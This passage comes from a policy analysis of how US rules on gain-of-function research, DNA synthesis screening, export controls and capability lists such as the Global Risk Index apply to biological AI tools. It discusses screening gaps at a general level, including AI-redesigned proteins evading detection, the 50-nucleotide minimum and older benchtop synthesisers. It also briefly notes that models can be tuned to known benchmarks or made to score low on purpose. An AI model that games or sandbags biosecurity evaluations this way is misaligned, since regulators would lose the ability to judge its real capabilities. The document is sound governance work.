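A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that "could potentially result in" one of these outcomes. The government can fund such a project only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it won't become the banned kind of research. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. Those who make a false statement can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

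### Why computational work is mostly exempt

The definition applies only to research "with a biological agent". An agent can be a microorganism, infectious material, a toxin, or a natural, engineered or synthesised component of a microorganism, if it can cause harm. A sequence stored on a computer doesn't fit this description, so developers can train ESM3 or run Evo 2 without working with an agent.

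The policy also applies when a design from in silico research leads to a proposal to make or alter an agent and the work would fall into either category. But purely computational work "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This exemption explicitly includes developing models and software, and using them to design new forms of biological agents. A university group with a federal grant could therefore train a model on viral genomes and use it to generate new ones. The ban or the review would apply once someone asked for federal money to make one of those viruses in a laboratory.

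The exception for entities of concern comes from a different part of the policy, on international research. That part covers all "life sciences research", which the policy defines to include bioinformatics, so it can apply to work that involves no biological agent. It bans federal funding for research conducted in a country of concern, and for research that an institution or individual of concern conducts anywhere outside the United States.

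This rule depends on who does the work and where, not on the type of model. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the ban applies to funding for researchers in China. So an American laboratory could not use a federal grant to pay for work in China with the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B, even on a model for sorting yeast enzymes. But if the laboratory downloaded the model and ran it in Ohio, the research wouldn't be conducted in a country of concern.

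The policy doesn't explain why it exempts other computational work. One likely reason is that much of the debate over gain-of-function research concerns laboratory accidents, and a computer model can't release a virus. The drafters anticipated that the exemption might need to change. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including in silico research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but doesn't call for a ban on its use in hazardous projects.

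### Problems with the definition

Several of the listed outcomes, such as "increasing" how easily an agent spreads, assume an earlier version to compare with, and a virus generated from scratch has none. A laboratory could argue that creating such a virus did not enhance anything, but the argument would probably fail. The policy refers to plans to "create or modify" an agent, and a footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules) as enhancing harmful consequences, so the drafters evidently meant to include new organisms. They could have avoided the dispute by adding an outcome for agents without a natural counterpart.

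AI predictions could also change a project's legal status. Under the policy, research has the potential for a listed outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". Suppose a laboratory plans a routine change to a virus, and a small predictor of pathogen properties gives the altered virus a high score for transmissibility. If the predictor is reliable, experts have reason to expect that outcome, and the researchers should halt the work and tell their funder.

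The policy can therefore affect how laboratories use small predictors, which most of the definitions based on compute or generality don't cover. It also gives laboratories a slight incentive not to run these predictors, although researchers who fail to recognise and report unexpected dangerous work can lose their funding too.

Scientists' main complaint is that the rules are vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording could complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was harsher and thought the policy would discourage infectious disease research in general. Officials had already suspended 40 projects under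 the 2025 executive order, about half of them on tuberculosis, and the suspensions remain in force for now.

Agencies are supposed to clarify the definition in their own guidance. One part of the policy gives them 120 days and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

Removing the tool from the definition has moved the uncertainty to other terms. A developer no longer has to decide whether its model is "primarily" biological or "general", but a laboratory has to judge whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk" of an outcome with "significant" consequences. This is probably a better question, because it concerns the harm directly and a biologist can usefully assess a specific experiment, although the answer is much harder to check than a FLOP count.

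### The November 2026 policy on DNA orders

Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins before building it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this screening to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily.

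The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) tied screening to federal research money. It recommended that suppliers screen their orders and presented screening as a way to reduce the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers largely certified their own compliance.

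On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The policy will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article by two Nuclear Threat Initiative staff members.

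To qualify, a supplier must send each order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Fifty nucleotides of DNA can encode about 16 amino acids, so the rule covers pieces far shorter than a typical gene. The supplier must also check who the customer is, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish the list of certified suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations.

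Under the policy, new benchtop synthesisers must not run any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use that meets NIST's conditions. Without this rule, a laboratory could use a synthesiser to avoid the supplier's checks.

These duties fall on suppliers and their customers because they turn designs into physical objects. A few companies receive orders from many laboratories, so checking orders takes far fewer inspectors than checking every model. The supplier also doesn't need to know which program produced a sequence. Developing ESM3 or Evo 2 creates no duty under the policy, but a developer may still have duties as a customer. For example, a federally funded group that repeated the ESM3 team's work and made new fluorescent proteins in the laboratory would have to order its DNA from a certified supplier.

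*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the shift from voluntary screening to verified compliance real progress. The policy also has stronger penalties. A violation can lead to the immediate loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and claims for defrauding the government. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

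### Recognising a designed sequence

Screening DNA orders requires a definition of which sequences are dangerous. The 2024 framework mostly defined them by their similarity to known sequences. According to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a sequence was "of concern" if its best match came from a federally regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism or toxin.

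That definition works well when someone orders a copy of a natural gene, but less well for new designs, because a protein's function depends on its shape and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. One harmless example is ESM3's fluorescent protein, which glows despite differing widely from any known sequence. If a design tool can preserve a dangerous function while changing most of the sequence, a definition based on resemblance will miss some dangerous designs.

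In 2025, a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. The team found that updates to the software greatly improved detection but did not make it perfect.

Another option is to define sequences by what they do. The 2024 framework was due to make that change in October 2026. According to a Rutgers notice to researchers, the definition would have included sequences "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", even if they didn't come from a regulated agent. This is broader, but "known" limits it to functions that somebody has already studied. It could also cover too much, since many harmless microbes have genes related to those that help pathogens infect their hosts.

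Under the November policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. It will also test screening services and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This should make it easier to respond to new design tools, because NIST can update a screening standard much faster than Congress can amend a statute. But the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and according to 王, Endy doubted the agency would get enough to do so much work in a short time.

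### Privately funded work

Both 2026 policies rely on the government's power to attach conditions to its money. The table compares four cases involving a hypothetical virus that a biological AI tool designed.

| Case | July 2026 research policy | November 2026 screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| A federally funded university group trains a model and does no laboratory work | Not prohibited | No duty |
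| The group uses the grant to pay for part of the training in a country of concern | Funding banned | No duty |
| The group asks for federal money to make the virus | Banned, reviewed or allowed, depending on its likely properties | Must buy the DNA from a certified supplier |
| A company without federal funding makes the same virus | Oversight encouraged but not required | May buy from any supplier |

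The last case is the most serious gap. According to a footnote in the research policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation. The policy requires a university that receives any federal life sciences money to evaluate all of its life sciences research and report privately funded projects of concern every year. A company that has never taken federal money has no such duty, though ignoring the policy could count against it if it later applied for funding.

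The screening policy has a similar limit. The White House wants officials to encourage screening of every order, including those from private buyers, but NTI points out that there is no mechanism to enforce this. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone because running two systems would be awkward. But suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do.

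In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about the policy's reach abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers might adopt US standards without a treaty. The United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union, where the Commission has proposed a Biotech Act, are also working on screening. But the economic pressure on suppliers depends on how much of the market requires screening, and for now the US requirement covers only buyers with federal funding.

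Congress could close this gap. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports on a June open letter in which scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every provider selling to US customers. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law covering all suppliers. Major American DNA companies support such legislation, which isn't surprising, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

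Even a universal law would leave some ways around screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the 50-nucleotide minimum because shorter pieces don't have to be screened, according to 王. Gronvall noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in use, and that scientists can alter an organism's DNA without ordering a synthetic copy. Both experts questioned how much protection screening gives, but neither opposed it.

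### Export control lists

Export controls define goods in a third way, by technical specification. The US Commerce Control List and the EU's dual-use list name particular pathogens, toxins and types of equipment, and exporters need a licence to send listed items to certain destinations. For example, the US list covers automated DNA synthesisers that can produce continuous stretches longer than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5% in a single run. An engineer can check those figures without knowing the customer's intentions.

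Neither list names the weights of biological AI models. The US list does include one kind of biological software, programs that are made to operate the listed synthesisers and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. Evo 2 can propose genetic sequences, but its developers didn't make it to operate a synthesiser, so the entry almost certainly doesn't apply to it. AlphaFold 2 and ESM3 fit the description even less.

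In January 2025, the Commerce Department took a broader approach by adding an export control entry for the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule. No specialised biological model came close to that threshold. In another rule that January, the department added export controls on certain advanced laboratory instruments, partly because they could generate high-quality data for biological AI tools. That rule covered a source of training data without having to define the tools.

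Drafters would struggle to write a specification for biological model weights. The obvious measurable features are parameters, compute and training data, and using them would raise the same problems as the 2023 executive order. US export rules also generally exclude software that its developer has published for anyone to download. A new export-control entry could therefore restrict the closed version of ESM3, but it normally wouldn't affect ESM3-open or Evo 2.

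People who test AI models for biological risks complain that export controls hinder their work. The control lists cover some pathogens and toxins, along with technical information about producing them. Under US law, sharing controlled information with a foreign national can count as an export even if both people work in the same US office. A company that writes detailed test questions about regulated agents may therefore need a licence to share them with a foreign colleague or a safety institute abroad. The complaint seems fair, because the rule can delay a safety test without restricting the model being tested. A narrow exemption for approved testers would help, although the questions could be dangerous if they leaked.

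### Regulating after a tool is released

The great advantage of regulating experiments and orders is that drafters don't have to classify models. All eight test models get the same treatment. A developer can't escape the rules by adding text to the training data, keeping compute just below a threshold or describing a biology model as something else. The developers of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey also don't have to file anything merely because their tools handle biological data. Many tools pose little risk, and this approach burdens them far less than the biology branch of S. 5616 would have without its compute condition.

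The two US policies also complement each other. The research policy relies on scientists to assess their own projects honestly, so it is better suited to preventing reckless or careless work than to stopping someone who intends harm. Screening depends less on the customer's honesty, because the supplier checks both the sequence and the buyer.

The main weakness is timing, because by the time a supplier receives a suspicious order, the tool behind it may have been public for years, and nobody can recall open weights. Rejecting one order also doesn't prevent the same person from trying a different design or a less careful supplier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) calls controls on DNA synthesis and exports the primary regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but warns that governments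 lack the enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

These rules are therefore a poor substitute for all oversight of developers, but a good first choice where the alternative is a badly drawn definition. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers biological data, biological AI tools and synthesis screening in separate parts of its chapter on prevention. This division makes sense because limits on data or tool access can take effect before anyone has a dangerous design to order.

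Some technical measures would connect the two stages. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that adds a watermark to AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A DNA supplier could use the watermark to help judge whether an order is safe. However, the supplier could infer little from a missing watermark unless most developers used the system. A law could require them to use it, but would have to specify which tools must add the watermark.

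## Lists of dangerous capabilities and the Global Risk Index

A check before release would come sooner than rules on experiments and DNA orders, but officials would first have to identify which tools need one. Definitions based on compute, generality or purpose identify them poorly. A more direct approach is to list the capabilities that would be dangerous if misused and regulate the tools that have them.

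In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) presented this approach to a US House subcommittee on December 17, 2025. Pannu is a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and lead author of the earlier paper on capabilities of concern. She asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define "the narrow subset of biological AI models that pose societal risks". CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests chatbots with the leading AI companies, which voluntarily report their own safety results to it.

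### What Congress would delegate

Pannu's list of recommendations describes the new power as defining which models pose societal risks, but later in the testimony CAISI would "define capabilities of concern" for those models. Under a statute that had CAISI designate models, each developer would know whether its models were covered, but the agency would have to find every model first. A list of capabilities would apply immediately, even to models CAISI had never heard of, but developers would have to judge for themselves whether their models qualified. Congress could combine the two approaches by having CAISI publish a list and rule on doubtful cases.

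CAISI would have to review the list at least every six months, and more often if the technology required it, whereas S. 5616 sets reviews every two years. CAISI could also change the list without a new law. The faster schedule suits the field, because the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's April 2026 survey had appeared since September 2024, or more than 60 a month. At that rate, about 380 new models would appear between six-month reviews.

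Frequent changes would burden developers. A university project can last for years, so a model could become regulated halfway through its training. Congress could exempt work already under way, but that would also exempt the work that prompted the change.

Delegation would probably survive a legal challenge if Congress wrote it clearly. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but under that decision Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. The phrase "societal risks" is the weaker point because it gives CAISI almost no guidance. One administration could read it as covering only models that might help start a pandemic, and the next could extend it to anything that might contaminate a crop. Congress would need to specify how large a harm it meant.

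The authority to define a category also doesn't create duties for developers of the models in it. Pannu wanted test results to trigger predefined safety standards. For example, if developers built a general model that could reliably design working viruses, the standards might forbid them to release its code or weights. In the testimony, Pannu also asked for evaluation methods to use "prior to development", when there is no model to test. A rule at that stage would have to rely on the developer's plans, such as the intended purpose, training data and compute, which would bring back the problems of the older definitions.

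### Where the list comes from

The phrase "Capability of Concern" came up at a National Academies workshop on the benefits and risks of publishing computational studies of biological agents. According to Pannu, recommendations from the workshop included a list of these capabilities, modelled on the categories of "dual-use research of concern" in US research policy. An authoritative working group would also set tiers of oversight, so that researchers could share low-risk work openly while high-risk work was assessed further. The list was meant to help scientists assess their own work, and even a vague list can do that. Regulation would need a more precise list, because developers who face penalties need to know exactly what it covers.

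Pannu and colleagues made a first attempt at a list of dangerous capabilities in May 2025. They gave an example of a matching AI capability for each category of risky experiment in the government's 2024 research policy. The July 2026 policy keeps similar categories, such as making a pathogen easier to spread, so a list like this would still match the current rules for laboratories.

Converting a list of experiments into a list of capabilities requires judgment, because each entry needs a verb for what the tool does. An experiment either increases a virus's transmissibility or it doesn't, but a tool might predict transmissibility, rank changes proposed by a scientist, or propose changes itself. The verb "design" would exclude the small pathogen predictor, while "assist" may include a program that only draws the virus's proteins on a screen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan,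 Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) separates several of these levels of capability, from predicting a structure to producing a viable organism with hazardous properties, and treats each as a distinct technical achievement. A good list would specify the level of capability as well as the trait, such as transmissibility.

Two other groups select tools of concern by function. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, count predictive and generative tools as potentially risky but exclude those that only visualise, annotate or analyse existing biological material, because these don't remove the main obstacles to making a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that contribute to design, optimisation and experimental planning, and leaves out many defensive and analytic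 ones. Both approaches would exclude much harmless software, but the classification of some tools would still be disputed, since a program that analyses a sequence often does so by predicting something about it.

### Why capabilities and not pathogens

Governments have traditionally regulated biological hazards by listing organisms. Pannu and colleagues advised against doing the same for AI tools. Biotechnologists increasingly use parts of organisms to confer new traits, so a hazard may not belong to any listed species. A list can also make officials complacent about whatever isn't on it. The paper cites an influential 2006 National Academies report that concluded nobody could predict exactly how a future attacker would misuse biology.

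Pannu and colleagues concede that pathogen lists have one big advantage, which is that they create bright lines that are easy to follow. A laboratory knows whether it has a listed virus, but may not know whether its model can predict immune escape well enough to count as dangerous. The paper would therefore keep the lists for controlling access to whole organisms, including through export controls, and use capabilities for AI models.

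They would also test first for capabilities that could help create a transmissible agent capable of causing a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals, plants or the wider environment. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread can still kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting. Under this ranking, they would test a tool for studying how viruses spread before a tool for designing toxins. That seems reasonable for an agency with few testers, but a statute that covered only the first priority would by design leave out some dangerous tools.

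At the time of the paper, scientists had fully realised and validated only one of its examples, and most of the list described what models might do later. Pannu told Congress that current models still had significant performance limitations and that only a narrow set warranted oversight. The case for the proposal therefore rests partly on forecasts, which is one reason to let an agency revise the list rather than rely on Congress to get it right the first time.

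### Sorting 1,131 tools

In 2025, RAND Europe and the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, the only large attempt to apply this approach to real tools. The Centre had already argued that narrow biological tools would probably need different measures from frontier chatbots. The index is a research project without legal force, but it shows how much work a capability-based rule would involve.

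Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation, sets out the method in six steps. The team defined categories, searched for tools, made a shortlist, studied the field as a whole, assessed individual tools and gave each a composite score. It used eight categories:

- viral vector design (vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy)
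- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation

These categories describe ordinary scientific work, and a tool's category alone is not enough to tell whether the tool is dangerous. They helped the team cover the whole field, including areas such as vaccine design that a search for "dangerous AI" might have missed.

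The search and selection went as follows.

| Stage | Number of tools | How the team arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 890 | Published papers |
| Expert suggestions | 196 | Crowdsourcing |
| Targeted search | 45 | Additional searching |
| Unique tools | 1,131 | The three sources combined |
| Shortlist | 367 | Potential frontier capabilities |
| Assessed in detail | 57 | A varied set of leading tools |
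| Red | 13 | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | Action to consider |
| Neither | 29 | No immediate action required |

Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107, a small difference that doesn't affect the later stages. The tools came from 76 countries, and almost as many appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The 57 tools in the final stage came from 24 countries, so a US capability list would not apply directly to many of them.

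The team assessed only 57 of the 1,131 tools it found, or about 5%. It picked them from the shortlist to cover a range of tasks, types of tool and capabilities relevant to misuse. That is a sensible way to explore a varied field, but it means the results can't be projected onto the rest. The team rated 13 of the 57 Red, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential. "Highest-performing" is a little too strong, since the team also selected for variety. It would also be wrong to put the share at 1% by dividing the 13 by all 1,131 tools, because some of the 1,074 unassessed tools might also have been rated Red.

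### What goes into a Red rating

The composite score combines two main judgements: the tool's misuse-relevant capabilities (what it can do that might help someone cause harm) and its maturity and availability (how well developed it is and how easily people can get it). Lee and colleagues likewise describe the index's priorities as reflecting "maturity, availability, and misuse potential". Red marks a tool of high concern, while Amber marks one that needs case-by-case follow-up.

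Zakaria lists these components without their weights, which a legal version of the index would have to state. Suppose a regulator scored capability and availability from 0 to 10. A free program for sorting yeast enzymes might get 1 for capability and 10 for availability, and a closed tool with a worrying ability might get 9 and 2. Adding the scores gives both tools 11, while multiplying them gives the yeast program 10 and the closed tool 18. If the regulator required at least 7 for capability before considering availability, the yeast program would be excluded however many people downloaded it. This last rule seems the best fit for a statute, because wide use doesn't make a harmless tool dangerous.

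Including availability also means that two tools with identical abilities could get different ratings because one is open and the other is behind a controlled interface. This would let a regulator treat the closed and open versions of ESM3 differently, which the scholarly definitions don't do, and it would give developers a reason to restrict access to a worrying tool. But a regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model openly needs to know how dangerous it would be once open. For that decision, the agency should rate the model as if everyone already had it.

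The same feature complicates the widely quoted finding that 8 of the 13 tools rated Red (61.5%) were fully open source. If availability raises a tool's score, open tools are more likely to be rated Red, so this figure is partly a product of the method. A more informative result, reported by Chan and colleagues, is that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. There was therefore no sign that developers were restricting access to the riskier tools more tightly. With 57 tools, though, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the analysis could have missed a weak tendency.

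Other experts might have rated the same tools differently. Chan and colleagues sort types of capability, rather than individual tools, into tiers. They place data analysis in the lowest tier and reserve the highest mostly for capabilities that get around existing safeguards or reduce human oversight. They rate protein design only "Moderate". In the index, by contrast, protein engineering had the most tools needing immediate attention, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a weekend hackathon. Both results can be right, because protein engineering is a very large category and can contain many of the worrying tools even if the typical one is unremarkable.

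Chan and colleagues describe their tiers as a heuristic with no validated scoring system behind it. Any scheme based on expert opinion calls for similar caution. *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025) develops a related method for judging which life science technologies might raise biosecurity risks as they mature, and recommends consulting a broader variety of experts. A regulator using such scores would need to record who gave them and why, so that a developer could contest a rating on the evidence.

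### The observatory

An index of this kind goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team studied them. Epoch AI's later survey found more models introduced since September 2024 than the index had found in total since 2019, although the two projects searched in different ways.

RAND is building a continuously updated version of the index because existing assessments, including its own, are "mostly static and descriptive", according to its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The observatory would eventually search the web automatically for new tools. A language model trained for the field would read their technical descriptions and make a first estimate of risk, and experts would review the tools it flagged. This would make a six-month review much more practical, because CAISI could start from a current inventory instead of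 repeating the search each time.

The automated first estimate is the weak point. Experts can correct the language model when it wrongly flags a harmless tool, but they may never look at a dangerous tool that it fails to flag. Developers could also learn to describe their tools in ways that avoid flags, particularly if a flag had legal consequences. Experts could roughly estimate how many dangerous tools the system misses by checking a random sample of the unflagged ones.

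The second part of the project is a calculator for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate. This restriction matters because a developer who needed a low score could keep changing the answers until they got one. The calculator could still be useful as a free aid for a small academic group that has never thought about misuse.

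### Finding out what a tool can do

Capability is more closely tied to risk than compute is. A compute-based rule would treat GEMME, the tiny program that outperformed much larger protein models at predicting the effects of mutations, as trivial, whereas a capability test would at least measure how well it works. But capability is harder to determine, because someone has to discover it, while the amount of compute is already in the developer's records.

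Developers often don't know what other people could do with their tools. Pannu pointed out that the same general biological model might design a harmless virus for gene therapy or a more dangerous one. A team that built a model to improve vaccines will have measured how well it does that, but probably won't have looked for unwanted abilities.

The Johns Hopkins center's earlier proposal would have covered models whose developers claim a capability of concern. That test is easy to apply, since officials only have to read the paper, but it penalises developers for being open. A developer could avoid it by leaving out the claim or by never testing for the capability. A rule that covers what a model "can" do is fairer, but it must also require checks, at least for models in the more sensitive categories.

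Checking whether a model can design something dangerous is difficult because scientists usually have to make the designed sequence and test it in cells or animals to learn whether it works. If it works, they have made something dangerous. Pannu and colleagues note the risk of accidents in such work.

The July 2026 US research policy could also bar federal funding for an experiment meant to prove that a model can make a virus more transmissible. CAISI therefore probably couldn't fund the most direct test of the capabilities it was supposed to list.

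One alternative is to test the model on a safe stand-in, which officials have called a "peaceful proxy". Testers might check whether the model can change a comparable trait in a harmless protein or in a virus that infects only bacteria. An ideal proxy would measure the relevant ability accurately without creating a serious hazard. Participants in a workshop reported in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* also asked for safe proxy environments. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory work with safe proxies as evidence that design tools still had limited ability to produce proteins that both function and evade screening.

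It is difficult to choose how close the proxy should be to the real target. Researchers have used genome models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs were viable. Chan and colleagues stress that designing a viable organism is different from designing one with hazardous properties, so this success doesn't show that the same models could design a human pathogen. A test with a closer relative of a human pathogen would be more informative but more dangerous. A poor result is ambiguous too, because the model might know less about the proxy than about the real target.

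Testers can evaluate predictive tools more safely by training a model only on data from before a certain date and asking it to predict what scientists found afterwards. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends this baseline for studies of biological tools. For example, testers could check a predictor of viral evolution against variants that appeared after the cutoff, without creating anything new. The method can't show how well the tool works on changes that haven't occurred in nature, which are the ones a regulator would worry about most.

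Purely computational tests are cheaper still. The developers of Evo 2 adapted the ProteinGym mutation tests for their biosecurity evaluation. Such tests can be standardised, so two laboratories should get the same score. But Chan and colleagues warn that a model can sometimes do well on a sequence benchmark by using simple features, such as sequence length, without having learned the biology. The test questions may also resemble the training data, and developers can tune a model to a known test, so a high score can overstate a model's ability. A developer could also produce a low score on purpose.

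*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) left biological foundation models out of its evaluation because there were no standardised benchmarks. Several test sets have appeared since then, but some of the best known, including the Virology Capabilities Test, consist of written questions for chatbots and can't be used on a model that only processes sequences. A working group described by NTI (2026) aims to produce voluntary guidance on methods and reporting for both kinds of model and the interactions between them. It won't certify individual models, so a regulator would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

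### Assessing tools from published papers

The Global Risk Index avoids most of these hazards because it is a first pass, meant to identify tools for deeper assessment, such as interactive or computational testing. Its ratings could draw on what developers and other scientists had already published, without anyone having to run a model or make anything. A reader can learn from a paper what data the developers used, which tasks the tool performs, whether anyone confirmed its predictions in a laboratory, and whether the code is available.

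Reading first also makes later testing more efficient. Suppose that 1% of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, or 12, really had a capability of concern. Suppose too that a test correctly identified 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Testing every model would flag about 11 of the 12, along with

1,184 × 0.05 ≈ 59

harmless models. If reviewers first used the literature to narrow the field to 100 models without losing any of the 12, the same test would flag the same 11 or so but only about 4 harmless ones. These rates are hypothetical, but the pattern holds whenever dangerous tools are rare. The saving disappears if the first pass discards the models that matter.

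Authors want to impress other scientists, so their papers may exaggerate what a tool does well, and they seldom report failures or abilities they didn't look for. A company's internal model may have no paper. A low rating based on the literature is therefore rather weak evidence that a tool doesn't need a closer look, though a high rating is good evidence that it does.

The rating also does not establish that a tool poses a risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, written in late 2024, noted that there were no known cases of anyone causing real-world harm with a biological AI tool. It criticised assessments that consider capabilities "in the abstract", and called for studies of the whole chain from a computer design to a deployed agent. Such studies would also compare what people can do with a tool to what they could already do without it. This is a fair objection to banning a tool because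 of its rating, but a weaker one to using the rating to decide whom to ask for more information, since the full studies would take far longer than the six months between reviews.

The workshop participants in RAND's report proposed "if–then" thresholds as a practical middle course. Officials would decide in advance that if a model reached a certain measurable result, its developer would have to take a certain precaution, and they could act on this before anyone had calculated the overall risk. Pannu and colleagues proposed something similar. Their possible precautions included limiting who can use a model and having the government weigh its risks and benefits. They also wanted developers to disclose the required precautions before training. A threshold set afterwards is easy to adjust so that the finished model passes.

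### Keeping part of the list private

A detailed list of dangerous capabilities, matched to the tools that have them, would help the people it was meant to stop. The public version of the index doesn't name its 57 finalists. Manlangit and colleagues believe this was deliberate and followed the same practice, reasoning that a list of high-capability tools and the gaps in their regulation could guide misuse.

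RAND plans to keep this separation in its observatory. The public website will have summaries and charts, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. Lee and colleagues used a private version of the index to write questions for testing AI agents, so restricted information can still support safety research. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system for developers to share test materials with one another and with governments, since some companies won't publish their evaluations.

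Secrecy makes the index's ratings harder to check, because anyone who doubts a Red rating doesn't know which tool received it. Manlangit and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted to compare US and UK rules with the index's protein engineering tools. They built a substitute list from Epoch AI's data, identifying 42 American and 11 British models, but it left out some influential protein models that Epoch AI had filed under "General purpose".

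A binding rule can't be entirely secret, because developers have to know what it requires. Officials could publish the broad capabilities and the precautions they require, keep the test questions and exact scores private, and tell each developer its own result. The developer could then appeal without seeing anyone else's rating. Cryptography might eventually help too. Chan and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that a particular model got a stated score on a particular test without revealing the model's weights. The proof wouldn't cover abilities that the test didn't measure, and running it on a large biological model would still be expensive.

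### Tools that fit no category

Zakaria warns that "static categories miss risk at boundaries", even though the project began by defining eight of them. The lines between biological design tools, foundation models and general AI are blurring, and a rigid scheme handles unusual cases badly. The test models illustrate the problem. The table below sorts them by function and notes what a reviewer would need to find out, but doesn't rate them.

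| Test model | Likely category in the index | What a reviewer would need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Protein engineering | How it performs in tests, which need the developer's cooperation |
| ESM3-open | Protein engineering | How it performs in the same tests, which any qualified group could run |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein engineering | Whether to assess its predictions and designs separately |
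| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Genetic modification and genome design | How far results from harmless stand-ins apply to other organisms |
| Galactica-120B | None that clearly fits | Whether its text or its sequences matter more |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein engineering | Whether the list includes tools that only support design |
| Small fine-tuned predictor | Pathogen property prediction | Whether its predictions hold up on new data |
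| General language-model agent | Experimental design, simulation and automation, at least in part | Which other programs to connect during the test |

A capability-based approach doesn't exempt a small predictor from review because of its size or narrowness. It also lets officials clear a large model that turns out to be harmless. However, it provides no simple yes-or-no test. Under the 2023 executive order, a developer could largely tell from a compute figure whether a model was covered, but a capability-based approach requires someone to look at the evidence for every model in a relevant category.

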